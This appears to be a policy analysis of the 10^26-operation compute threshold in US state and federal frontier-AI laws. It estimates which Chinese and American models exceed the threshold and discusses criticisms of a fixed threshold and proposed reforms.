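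These developers' safety frameworks do not follow the 10^26-operation threshold. NVIDIA sorts models by its own risk factors, which it calls "a more effective proxy for risk than relying on compute thresholds". *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework* (Krishna, Memelli and colleagues, 2026) describes how Amazon applied its framework to a lighter model in its range.

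Some of the policies would not satisfy SB 53, which requires a large frontier developer to explain how it sets thresholds for judging whether a model's abilities could pose a catastrophic risk. METR found capability thresholds in nine of the twelve policies. The exceptions were NVIDIA's, Naver's and Cohere's, which suggests that those three companies did not write their policies to comply with the law.

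A document that cites SB 53 as a legal duty is much better evidence. At least three of the twelve companies have issued one: Anthropic and xAI in December 2025 and OpenAI in May 2026. All three companies are above or probably above the threshold, and each document is separate from the company's policy on METR's list. Titles can mislead, because OpenAI's SB 53 document is called the Frontier Governance Framework, a name Microsoft was already using for its voluntary policy when METR made its count.

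## Chinese developers

There is no good evidence that any Chinese model took more than 10^26 operations to train. The highest estimate for a Chinese model, 3.6 × 10^25, is about a third of the threshold, and the published sizes of the newest DeepSeek and Moonshot AI models suggest even lower totals. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, is the hardest to judge because there is little evidence on its latest models. Chinese firms have enough chips for a training run of 10^26 operations, so one could cross the threshold soon.

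### Models up to 2025

Four Chinese models are on Epoch AI's 2025 list of models over 10^25 operations. Epoch AI calculated three of the totals from parameters and data: 2.5 × 10^25 for ByteDance's Doubao-pro, 1.2 × 10^25 for Zhipu's GLM-4 and 1.1 × 10^25 for Huawei's Pangu Ultra. It gave all three totals its best grade, "High-precision".

The fourth, Zhipu's GLM-4-Plus, has the highest figure, 3.6 × 10^25 operations, but the weakest evidence. The figure is estimated from test scores, and given that method's usual errors, there is about an 11 per cent chance that the true total is over 10^26. Alibaba's Qwen2.5 72B, at 7.9 × 10^24, and DeepSeek-V2, at 1.0 × 10^24, used too little compute to make the list.

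Epoch AI could have missed a larger Chinese model, because it exhaustively reviewed the releases of only one Chinese company, ByteDance. But it also searched two leaderboards that focus on China, CompassRank and CompassArena, where a released model trained with more than 10^26 operations would probably have appeared unless it was very inefficient.

### DeepSeek V4

DeepSeek publishes both inputs to the formula based on parameters and data for its newest models. According to the company's technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, 49 billion of them active for each token, and DeepSeek pre-trained it on 33 trillion tokens. At six operations per active parameter per token, pre-training took about 9.7 × 10^24 operations (6 × 4.9 × 10^10 × 3.3 × 10^13), just under a tenth of the threshold.

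V4-Pro would have needed about 340 trillion training tokens to reach 10^26 operations. The smaller V4-Flash, with 13 billion active parameters and 32 trillion training tokens, comes to 2.5 × 10^24 operations.

Post-training is very unlikely to push the total above 10^26 operations. DeepSeek first trained separate expert models for areas such as mathematics and coding, then trained a single model to imitate all of them. Even if the experts' training counts towards the legal total, post-training would have to use more than nine times as much computing as pre-training to exceed the threshold. That would take about 230 trillion tokens, assuming about eight operations per active parameter for each token that a model writes and learns from.

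### Kimi K3 and K3.1 Pro

Moonshot AI, a Beijing start-up, makes the Kimi models. Kimi K2 has 32 billion active parameters and was pre-trained on 15.5 trillion tokens (*Kimi K2*, 2025), which comes to 3.0 × 10^24 operations. Kimi K3, released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, of which 104 billion are active, according to its model card (Moonshot AI, *Kimi K3*). *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026), which examines the released configuration, gives the same numbers.

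The number of tokens K3 would have needed to reach the threshold depends on its active parameters. For comparison, Moonshot trained K3 on 20,000 Nvidia chips from Alibaba's cloud, according to a Bloomberg report summarised by The Next Web. Bloomberg's sources said the chips were H200s, which do as many operations per second as H100s but have more memory. Alibaba disputes the chip type but not the deal.

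| Pre-training tokens | Training compute | Days on 20,000 H200s at 35% utilisation |
|---|---|---|
| 15.5 trillion (as for Kimi K2) | 9.7 × 10^24 | 16 |
| 33 trillion (as for DeepSeek-V4-Pro) | 2.1 × 10^25 | 34 |
| 100 trillion | 6.2 × 10^25 | 103 |
| 160 trillion | 1.0 × 10^26 | 165 |

Moonshot's K3 is probably below the threshold. The second row is the best guess, since DeepSeek's token count is the best-documented one for a Chinese model of that generation and the two companies' models came out three months apart. Moonshot would have had to use nearly five times as many tokens to reach 10^26 operations in pre-training alone.

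In post-training, Moonshot trained nine teacher models, one for each combination of three subject areas and three levels of reasoning effort, and had K3 learn from all of them, according to *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*, a blog post by genaiassembling. If pre-training took 2.1 × 10^25 operations and the teachers count toward the threshold, each teacher would have needed more than 40 per cent as much computing as pre-training to bring the total to 10^26, which is possible but would be extraordinary.

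There is no estimate of the computing used to train K3.1 Pro, which Moonshot released later in 2026. If Moonshot made it by training K3 further, the legal total includes the computing used to train K3, but the extra training would still have had to use several times as much computing as K3's pre-training to cross the threshold. K3.1 Pro is therefore probably below the threshold too, though this inference would not hold if Moonshot trained a new base model for it.

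### Qwen, Seed and GLM

Alibaba previewed Qwen 3.8 in July 2026 as a model with 2.4 trillion parameters, according to Tunguz. Training compute depends more on the number of active parameters, which make up 3 per cent of the total in DeepSeek-V4-Pro, 4 per cent in Kimi K3 and 10 per cent in NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra. A share of 3 to 10 per cent would give Qwen 3.8 between 73 and 240 billion active parameters, and training it on 33 trillion tokens would then take 1.5 to 4.8 × 10^25 operations. With 240 billion active parameters, it would cross the threshold at about 70 trillion tokens. Qwen 3.8 is probably below the threshold, but by a smaller margin than V4-Pro.

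ByteDance develops its models under the name Seed and serves them through its chatbot, Doubao. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) reports that Doubao has 345 million monthly users, and ByteDance needs a very large chip fleet just to serve them. Doubao-pro's training compute was a quarter of the threshold. A new flagship with four times as much would reach the threshold, and that increase would be a normal step for a developer of ByteDance's size. The status of its recent models is undetermined without compute figures, but ByteDance seems the likeliest of the Chinese developers to have crossed the threshold.

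Whether Zhipu's GLM-5.3 exceeds 10^26 operations is also undetermined, but it is more likely under than over. Its predecessor, GLM-5.2, scored below Kimi K3 on nearly every test in Moonshot's comparison, which is weak evidence against a very large training run.

| Model | Developer | Training compute | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2 | DeepSeek | 1.0 × 10^24 | Probably below |
| Qwen2.5 72B | Alibaba | 7.9 × 10^24 | Probably below |
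| Pangu Ultra | Huawei | 1.1 × 10^25 | Probably below |
| Doubao-pro | ByteDance | 2.5 × 10^25 | Probably below |
| GLM-4-Plus | Zhipu | 3.6 × 10^25 from test scores | Probably below |
| Kimi K2 | Moonshot AI | 3.0 × 10^24 in pre-training | Probably below |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | DeepSeek | 9.7 × 10^24 in pre-training | Probably below |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI | About 2 × 10^25 with 33 trillion tokens | Probably below |
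| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot AI | No estimate; under if built on K3 | Probably below |
| Qwen 3.8 | Alibaba | 1.5 to 4.8 × 10^25 with 33 trillion tokens | Probably below |
| Newest Seed models | ByteDance | No estimate | Undetermined |
| GLM-5.3 | Zhipu | No estimate | Undetermined |

### Chips inside China

American export controls bar Chinese developers from buying the most advanced AI chips. Fortune (2026) reports that Yutong Zhang, Moonshot's president, said the company "didn't have the luxury to simply scale up compute" and had to focus on efficiency instead.

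US and Chinese rules now allow little use of Nvidia chips in China. Chinese customers who order H200s must use them inside China, but Beijing has told its technology companies to limit Nvidia hardware to their operations abroad, according to Tom's Hardware. Nvidia has told investors that it is "effectively foreclosed" from the Chinese data centre market.

Huawei is the main domestic alternative, but *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) estimates that it will produce only about one twenty-fifth as much computing power as Nvidia. One bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor. Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of that memory in 2028, its output would be about 11 per cent of Nvidia's. Huawei's software is also less reliable, and Epoch AI expects Chinese developers to keep preferring Western chips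 for training when they can get them.

Everlyn and colleagues count over 24 gigawatts of data centre capacity in China and 56 in the United States. This gap is much smaller than the one in chips, so a lack of data centres is not what holds China back.

Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is probably one of China's largest AI data centres. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) estimated its computing power from satellite images. They counted the cooling units on each building to work out how much power its computers could draw, then used Huawei's chip sales to infer which chips were inside. This gave about 105,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B. Since a 910C is about three-quarters as fast as an H100, the site has the computing power of about 81,000 H100s (90 per cent interval: 36,000 to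 141,000). That is roughly 7 per cent of the capacity of SpaceXAI's Colossus 2, the largest AI data centre in the world.

Seven per cent of Colossus 2 is enough for a run of 10^26 operations. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) gives the dates and capacities below. The last column assumes that one developer has the whole site and runs it at 35 per cent utilisation.

| Date | H100-equivalents | Days to 10^26 |
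|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | 19,000 | 174 |
| May 2026 | 41,000 | 81 |
| August 2026 | 81,000 | 41 |
| December 2026 (projected) | 104,000 | 32 |
| Early 2028 (projected) | 141,000 | 23 |

Huawei is unlikely to give one customer the whole Horinger site, because the site probably serves many. With a tenth of it, a developer would need over a year to reach 10^26 operations. The company's chips are also split among many buyers nationwide. Huawei had sold about 907,000 of its 910C chips by the end of March 2026, equivalent to roughly 690,000 H100s. Together, those chips gave their Chinese buyers about as much computing power as SpaceXAI alone had at the end of 2025.

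Some Chinese developers have large domestic clusters of their own. Meituan, a food delivery company, says it trained a model with 1 trillion parameters on 50,000 Chinese-made chips. Cunningham examines this claim in *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims*. If those chips were as fast as the 910C, the cluster could do 10^26 operations in about 87 days. But Meituan's model is probably far below the threshold. Kimi K2 also has 1 trillion parameters, of which 32 billion are active, and a model with that many active parameters would need about 520 trillion training tokens to reach 10^26 operations.

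### Rented and overseas chips

Chinese companies can also rent computing power abroad, which matters more than anything Huawei is likely to build in the next year or two. Their remote access to foreign clouds amounts to about 1 million H100s in 2026 and will reach 2.8 million by the end of 2027, according to a South China Morning Post report summarised in ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026) ("China gets around US sanctions through the cloud"). The 2026 total is about twelve times Horinger's capacity, and a tenth of that total could do 10^26 operations in 33 days.

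Moonshot appears to have used some of this capacity. The White House says the company had access to Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation after the H100, through Southeast Asia, and The Next Web names Thailand. Adding 10,000 Blackwells to the 20,000 H200s for a whole run would cut the time needed to reach the threshold from 165 days to about 73. The Blackwells therefore weaken the hardware evidence that K3 is below the threshold, but do not affect the calculation from its parameters and tokens.

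The chip ceiling cannot rule out that ByteDance or Alibaba has exceeded the threshold, and it only narrowly constrains Moonshot. The case that DeepSeek's models and Moonshot's Kimi models are under the threshold depends on their small share of active parameters and, at least for DeepSeek, a known number of training tokens.

### How close they come to the leading models

The strongest models that anyone can download are now Chinese. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka used benchmark scores from the testing firm Artificial Analysis to estimate that the best of them, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months since January 2026 on its own index, and DeepSeek estimated that its V4-Pro model was three to six months behind.

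These figures may overstate the open models' capabilities. *How far behind are open models?* compared scores on 17 benchmarks and found a gap of 4 to 6 months on the public ones but 8 to 10 months on the private ones, whose questions developers cannot train on. In *On Kimi K3*, Mowshowitz also argues that K3 performs worse in practice than its test scores suggest, and notes that its preliminary result on Epoch AI's index was exactly on the existing trend for Chinese models.

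Even a ten-month lag is small given the difference in training compute. Training Kimi K3 probably took about 2 × 10^25 operations, and GPT-6 Astra took ten to twenty-five times as many. In Moonshot AI's own comparison, *Kimi K3* (2026), K3 trailed Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol overall but beat GPT-5.5, which is probably above the threshold, on all eight coding tests. The Decoder reports early assessments that put K3 level with Claude Opus 4.8, which is probably below the threshold.

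A developer can therefore stay below the threshold and still reach, some months later, a level of ability that another developer reached by crossing it. Efficiency explains much of this. Moonshot says that K3 gets about 2.5 times as much out of its computing as K2 did. So a strong score is poor evidence that a Chinese model is over 10^26, and the laws can miss models with dangerous skills. GLM-5.3, whose compute is undetermined, turned published security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users had received the fixes, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

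### Whether the state laws would reach a Chinese developer

As written, California's SB 53 would cover a Chinese company that crossed the threshold, because the law's definition of a frontier developer does not mention where the company or its chips are. But California courts generally presume that a state law does not govern conduct outside the state unless the legislature clearly meant it to. A company that trained a model in Inner Mongolia and used it only in China would have a strong argument that SB 53 did not apply.

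New York's RAISE Act is more explicit about its reach. It applies to frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating" in the state, as quoted in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Coverage depends on where the model is, so a developer with no office in New York can be covered if its model is deployed or operating there. Training the model in a rented New York data centre would also be enough.

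| What the developer does with a model over 10^26 | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| Sells access to users in the state | Covered | Covered |
| Publishes the weights, and companies in the state run them | Covered on the wording | Covered on the wording, since the model is operating there |
| Uses the model only in China | Covered on the wording, but a court might well disagree | Not covered |

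The middle row probably applies to Moonshot and DeepSeek, which release their models' weights (parameters) for anyone to download. California's law defines deploying a model as making it available to others for uses that include modifying and copying it, which fits a public download well. A developer that only posted the files on a website might still argue that it had not deployed the model in New York. But if a company in New York ran the model on its own servers, the model would be operating in the state whatever the developer intended.

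ByteDance, Alibaba and Huawei each earn far more than $500 million a year, so each would be a large frontier developer. Moonshot's status would depend on its own revenue, or on Alibaba's if Alibaba, an investor in Moonshot, controlled it. If Moonshot registered in New York, it would have to name every owner that had held 5 per cent or more of it in the past five years, as any privately held large developer must.

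### Downloadable weights and enforcement

Publishing the weights makes several of the duties hard to apply. Large developers must explain how they protect unreleased weights from theft, but this no longer matters once anyone can download the model. They must also report critical safety incidents, but they may never learn of incidents involving copies that people run on their own computers. Companies that host or run copies did not train the model, so they are not frontier developers and these duties would not pass to them.

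States would struggle to enforce these laws against a company with no staff or property in the United States. New York can impose penalties of up to $3 million for a repeated violation, but it might be unable to collect them. Alibaba would be more exposed to enforcement than a start-up that only publishes model weights, because its shares trade in New York. A state could try to stop Moonshot from selling direct access to its models, but copies of the weights already downloaded would keep working.

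A Chinese developer that releases its weights would find it hard to hide a model over the threshold, because anyone can count the parameters. DeepSeek also publishes its training token counts, which no leading American developer does for its flagship model.

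## How many models have crossed the threshold, year by year

By early December 2026, developers had released 14 models that are above or probably above the 10^26-operation threshold. All came from xAI, OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, and the oldest dates from February 2025. The total could be as low as 3 or as high as about 40, depending on how many of the models with uncertain status exceed the threshold. The count of 14 falls by half if models that share a base model are counted only once.

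### Counting versions and counting training runs

Epoch AI counts a model only if its developer did a new training run for it. For example, it counts DeepSeek-V3 and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 as one model because DeepSeek made R1 by post-training V3. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) excludes such variants because there are potentially many of them and they are hard to track, though some may matter in their own right.

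Under the state laws, two versions built on the same base model can each need a transparency report, so the number of versions is closer to the number of reports due than the number of training runs, which shows how often developers have paid for a run above the threshold.

When developers update their models quickly, the number of model versions grows faster than the number of pre-training runs. Between 18 November 2025 and 9 June 2026, six versions each set a new record for reasoning models on Epoch AI's capability index: Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2 Pro, GPT-5.3 Codex, GPT-5.4 Pro, GPT-5.5 Pro and Claude Fable 5. OpenAI probably built GPT-5.2, 5.3 and 5.4 on one base model, so the six versions came from about four pre-training runs.

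In the table, the low figure includes only models clearly above the threshold. The middle figure adds those probably above it, and the high figure adds every model whose status is undetermined. The totals are cumulative and cover only released models, including those with a limited release.

| Date | Unit | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | Versions | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| | Training runs | 0 | 0 | 0 |
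| End of 2025 | Versions | 2 | 3 | 16 |
| | Training runs | 1 | 2 | 10 |
| Early December 2026 | Versions | 3 | 14 | 40 |
| | Training runs | 2 | 7 | 26 |

The zeros for 2024 leave out two unreleased models that had probably already crossed the threshold. OpenAI probably finished training GPT-4.5 around September 2024, the month xAI began training Grok 3. Because the laws cover a model from the time its developer trains it, the 2024 count ranges from zero to two.

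By the end of 2025, Grok 3 and Grok 4 were clearly above 10^26 operations, and GPT-4.5 was probably above. Grok 4 appears to use Grok 3's base, so the three models count as only two training runs. Gemini 3 Pro is the strongest candidate for a third, and is slightly more likely than not to be over the threshold.

Eleven of the 14 versions in the middle count for 2026 came out that year. They reduce to seven training runs only if OpenAI built GPT-5.6 Sol on GPT-5.5, xAI continued training Grok 4.5 to make Grok 4.6, and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models all share one base. If all three assumptions are wrong, the middle count is ten.

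The high figures are unlikely to be right, because they count every undetermined model as over the threshold, and some of these, such as Amazon's Nova Premier and Zhipu's GLM-5.3, are more likely below it. They are not strict maximums, though, because they count Meta's Muse models and ByteDance's newest Seed models as one entry per family and exclude a few models that are probably below the threshold but may be above it. The low figure for 2026 is almost certainly too low, since Anthropic's December statement implies that at least one of its 2026 models is over the threshold.

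### Epoch AI's 2025 projection

In May 2025, Epoch AI projected how many models would pass 10^26 operations in each year up to 2030. It counted "notable" models, meaning those that are highly cited, expensive to train, widely used, state of the art or historically important. The projection has six inputs, and the first three determine the size of the largest training run in a given year:

- how much the developer spends on hardware for the run
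- how much computing a dollar of hardware buys
- how long the run lasts

For example, $5 billion buys about 139,000 H100s at $36,000 each, including servers and networking. Running at half their top speed for 100 days, they would do about 6 × 10^26 operations, slightly more than the estimate for Grok 3.

The other three inputs are the total number of notable models released each year, the number that use more than a tenth as much compute as the largest run, and how compute has been distributed across models since 2010. Each year, a few models have used nearly as much compute as the largest run, and most have used far less. Epoch AI adjusted this distribution to fit the number of models it expected near the largest run, then drew random samples from it to count how many would pass each threshold.

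The calculation covers three scenarios that differ in investment, the number of models, and how many of them come close to the largest run.

| | Conservative | Median | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware for the largest run in 2030 | $30 billion | $200 billion | $1 trillion |
| Notable models released in 2030 | 68 | 162 | 310 |
| Models near the largest run in 2030 | 3 | 11 | 56 |
| Models over 10^26 by the start of 2027 | About 10 | About 30 | About 80 |
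| Models over 10^26 by 2030 | 61 | 235 | 528 |

The median projection was 10 models over 10^26 operations by the start of 2026 and 80 by 2028. In the same projection, the first models over 10^27 operations would appear about a year after the first over 10^26, and more than 100 models would exceed 10^27 by 2030.

Over the first few years, the results depend most on how many models come close to the largest training run, and Epoch AI had little evidence about that number. A typical past year had three such models, and the upward trend was weak. By 2030 this number hardly matters, because a run of 10^26 operations would be ordinary by then and most models above that threshold would use far less compute than the largest.

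### Why the count is lower than the projection

Epoch AI's projection counts training runs. Counted that way, the middle figures are two runs at the end of 2025, against 10 projected, and seven in early December 2026, against about 30. Seven is below even Epoch AI's conservative scenario. Only the high figures, 10 and 26, come near its median projection.

Part of the gap between the count and the projection comes from missing information. The projection extrapolates from models with a compute estimate, and developers have disclosed less and less. If Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4 and a handful of others turned out to be over the threshold, the count would be much closer to the projection.

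But the shortfall is probably real as well. When Anthropic disclosed some information about its 2026 models, outside estimates went down. OpenAI probably used less computing for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5. The largest training run known to Epoch AI is hardly larger than the largest one known in early 2025.

In the median scenario, the largest run would keep growing by a factor of 4.6 each year. Starting from Grok 3's 4.6 × 10^26 operations in February 2025, it would reach about 7.5 × 10^27 by December 2026. The highest published estimate for any released model is 1.3 × 10^27, Vladimir Nesov's figure for Mythos 5. He made that estimate before Anthropic's disclosure led him to lower his others.

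Slower growth in the largest training run also reduces the number of smaller runs that cross the threshold. The largest run used about 5 × 10^26 operations, so a model trained with a tenth as much is at half the threshold. If the largest run had reached 7.5 × 10^27 operations, that model would be far above it. Many of the strongest models of 2025 and 2026, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.8, seem to be below the threshold for this reason.

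This may be a delay of a year or two, since chips are no longer the obstacle. If developers decide very large pre-training runs are worthwhile again, as xAI apparently has with Grok 5, the count could rise quickly.

### What observers said when SB 53 passed

While the California bill was before the legislature, its supporters could name only two developers publicly known to qualify, xAI and OpenAI. The draft at that time had a revenue test of $100 million instead of $500 million, but both companies would have met either test.

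Shortly after the bill became law, the Carnegie Endowment (2025), a Washington think tank, wrote that outside analysts put "only a few models" over the threshold, including recent ones from OpenAI and xAI. That is consistent with a count of two or three training runs at the end of 2025. Carnegie also expected other major developers to cross the threshold soon, which very probably happened with Gemini 4 Argon and Anthropic's Mythos models.

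The number of firms with a model above the threshold has grown from two to four, or five if one of Meta's Muse models is also above it. That is at or just below the bottom of the range Brookings gave for the law's coverage, five to eight companies. The number of model versions above the threshold has grown much faster, from three to 14 in one year, because the same few firms keep releasing new ones.

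### The criticisms of a fixed threshold

The 10^26 figure predates the state laws. The Biden administration used it in a 2023 executive order, before any model on the market had passed it. The Center for Data Innovation's *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026), by Michelle Lopes Maldonado, states that the number had no strong technical basis then and fits worse every year.

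Citing a projection by Epoch AI, Maldonado complains that a threshold meant for a handful of systems will cover more than 200 by 2030, and that developers of harmless models will have to pay for risk frameworks, audits and reports. The evidence for this is weak so far. The count is well behind the projection, all four firms with models above or probably above the threshold earn far more than $500 million a year, and no small developer is known to have crossed it.

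Her other main complaint, that compute is becoming a worse guide to ability, is better supported. Developers keep finding ways to train an equally good model with fewer operations. According to Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow*, efficiency has often doubled every 16 months, which is a factor of 1.7 a year. Epoch AI cites estimates of 1.8 to 5.3 times a year. Over the three years since the executive order, those rates compound to a gain of roughly 5 to 150 times. A developer could now use 2 × 10^25 operations, or perhaps fewer than 10^24, to match a model trained with 10^26 in 2023.

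In 2026, some of Anthropic's models advanced the frontier with less than 10^26 operations, and Moonshot's Kimi K3 beat GPT-5.5 on coding tests, though its training probably used a fifth of the threshold. Models below the threshold can also be unsafe. The Carnegie Endowment pointed out that DeepSeek's models fall outside the law, even though US government testers found them far easier to hijack or persuade to ignore their safeguards than OpenAI's and Anthropic's.

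Maldonado adds that developers can shrink a large model into a cheaper one that keeps much of its ability. She lists four methods: distillation, quantisation (storing the parameters as less precise numbers), pruning (deleting parameters that contribute little) and sparse upcycling (converting a finished model into a mixture of experts). The original model's training compute counts towards the new total for the last three, so distillation is the main loophole. New York's original act covered distilled models, but legislators dropped that provision in March 2026 when they adopted California's wording.

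Reasoning models also weaken the link between training compute and performance, because the laws don't count the computing these models do while answering. A developer that doubles the time its model spends on each question may get better results without adding to the training total. The laws do count reinforcement learning, so they capture part of the shift to reasoning models.

A developer planning a run of 1.05 × 10^26 operations could shorten it by 5 per cent, save about $8 million at rental prices, and stay under the threshold with an almost equally good model. A firm that has never trained a frontier model would then avoid all the duties, but OpenAI or xAI would avoid only the transparency report and incident reports for that one model, because their earlier models already make them frontier developers.

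These criticisms imply opposite changes to the threshold. It should rise over time if the laws are meant to cover only the few developers with the largest models, but fall as training becomes more efficient if they are meant to cover any model above some level of dangerous ability. Maldonado wants a definition based on what models can do because a single number can't serve both purposes.

### The case for keeping it

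The main advantage of a compute threshold is that a developer can easily apply it before training starts. The developer knows how many chips it has reserved and how large its model and data will be, so it can calculate the total compute in advance. It can test for dangerous abilities only once there is a model to test. This timing matters in California, where a company becomes a frontier developer when it begins training.

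Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank, accepts that the law's compute and revenue tests give it a "clear and narrow scope" for now. It notes that former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt was among those who recommended the 10^26 threshold. It worries that in later years a fixed threshold would miss powerful new models trained with less compute and still flag older, inefficient ones.

The revenue test partly addresses the complaint about burdens. As more models cross the threshold, the added burden is small if the same large companies make all of them, and a start-up that crossed it would have only the lighter duties.

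Outsiders cannot reliably check which models pass the threshold, and a definition based on ability, like the one in Google's safety framework, would not solve that problem.

### Moving the line down

Anthropic has proposed lowering the state threshold to 10^25 operations, and a draft federal bill uses the same figure. In October 2026, the technology investor David Sacks objected to the bill, calling it "Anthropic-written" and warning that it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026).

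If the threshold were lowered to 10^25 operations, Microsoft, NVIDIA, Mistral, ByteDance, Zhipu and probably Moonshot would also have frontier models, according to published estimates. Several of these are start-ups, which supports Sacks's point about the threshold on its own. Whether they would face heavy duties depends on the accompanying revenue test, and Anthropic's proposal to the states covers only large developers.

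The European Union uses a threshold of 10^25 operations, with more flexibility than the American states allow. A developer can rebut the AI Act's presumption of systemic risk by showing that its model is less capable than the most advanced ones. The European Commission can also change the threshold as algorithms and hardware improve. The Center for Data Innovation contrasts this with California, whose law requires only a yearly reassessment, and asks Congress to have the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation write a definition based on risky abilities and update it regularly.

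### California's review

California's Department of Technology must complete its first yearly review of SB 53's definitions by 1 January 2027, but it can only recommend changes. An earlier draft of the bill would have let the state's attorney general update the definition of a large developer. Under the final law, any change to the threshold requires new legislation.

Two other reports will probably influence legislators. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) set out the first version of California's approach, "trust but verify", in which companies manage and disclose their own risks and the state checks their claims. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), which the Carnegie Endowment published on 10 November, is about putting that principle into practice. Ziosi and colleagues treat the question of which companies to cover as still open, and list it first among the choices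 California has to make early in implementation. They expect those choices to shape how the state manages risk for years. One reason scope matters so much to them is that they see SB 53 partly as a way to produce evidence about AI risks, and a developer outside the threshold produces none.

The state government went further eight days later. Its report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, recommends mandatory safety standards, independent testing from training through deployment, and powers to order the shutdown of dangerous models and to cap the use of AI systems in designing their own successors. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) describes the standards as ones "that all AI companies must follow".

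Taken literally, that would remove the compute threshold for the new standards and cover companies such as Cohere and Arcee as well as OpenAI. But the same announcement refers to oversight for "powerful AI models", so legislators may well keep some kind of threshold. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has said he will work with legislators from January to carry out the recommendations.

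### The FRONTIER Act

A federal bill keeps the 10^26 threshold but relies on it less. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act with four colleagues on 23 July 2026 (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026) gives the full list of sponsors). Its definitions of frontier model and frontier developer are close to those in the state laws. Above that entry level, duties depend on money, as Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) sets out:

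| Tier | Revenue | Spending on AI development | Main added duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Any | Any | Transparency reports, incident reports |
| Large | Over $50 million | At least $1 billion | Published framework, yearly audit, registration |
| Very large | Over $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Continuous assessment by a licensed outside body |

*The FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) measures these amounts over the previous 36 months and includes affiliates. Spending covers general development, training, fine-tuning, security and evaluation, however the company accounts for it.

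The bill's spending test would classify some firms differently from the state laws. A start-up that had trained a frontier model, spent $1.2 billion on AI in three years and earned $60 million would be large under the bill but not in California, New York or Illinois. An established company with a frontier model, $800 million in yearly revenue and $300 million of AI spending would be large in all three states but not under the bill. The test also suits a period when final training runs are a small part of developers' spending. OpenAI's projected spending on research computing for 2024 and 2025 would exceed the $10 billion bar by itself, regardless of how much computing GPT-5's training used.

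A company that spent $20 billion on AI but never trained a model above 10^26 operations would still have no duties. Microsoft would be in that position if its models are as far under the threshold as its disclosures suggest.

The July bill would let a new official in the Commerce Department raise the compute, revenue and spending thresholds by rule, but not lower them. The official could therefore shorten a list that grew too long, but could not expand it to cover dangerous models trained with less than 10^26 operations, which efficiency gains will make more common. The official would also have 180 days to write criteria for a "substantial" modification of a model, which would help settle whether an updated version needs a new report.

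The July version would also have barred states from imposing new duties of this kind, a clause aimed at the three state laws. Trahan has since revised the bill. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes the revised bill as one of three before Congress, none of which overrides stronger state laws. Of the other two, the SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies, and Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Under a licensing system like that, a developer that wrongly judged its model to be outside the law would risk releasing it illegally, which is much more serious than a missing transparency report.
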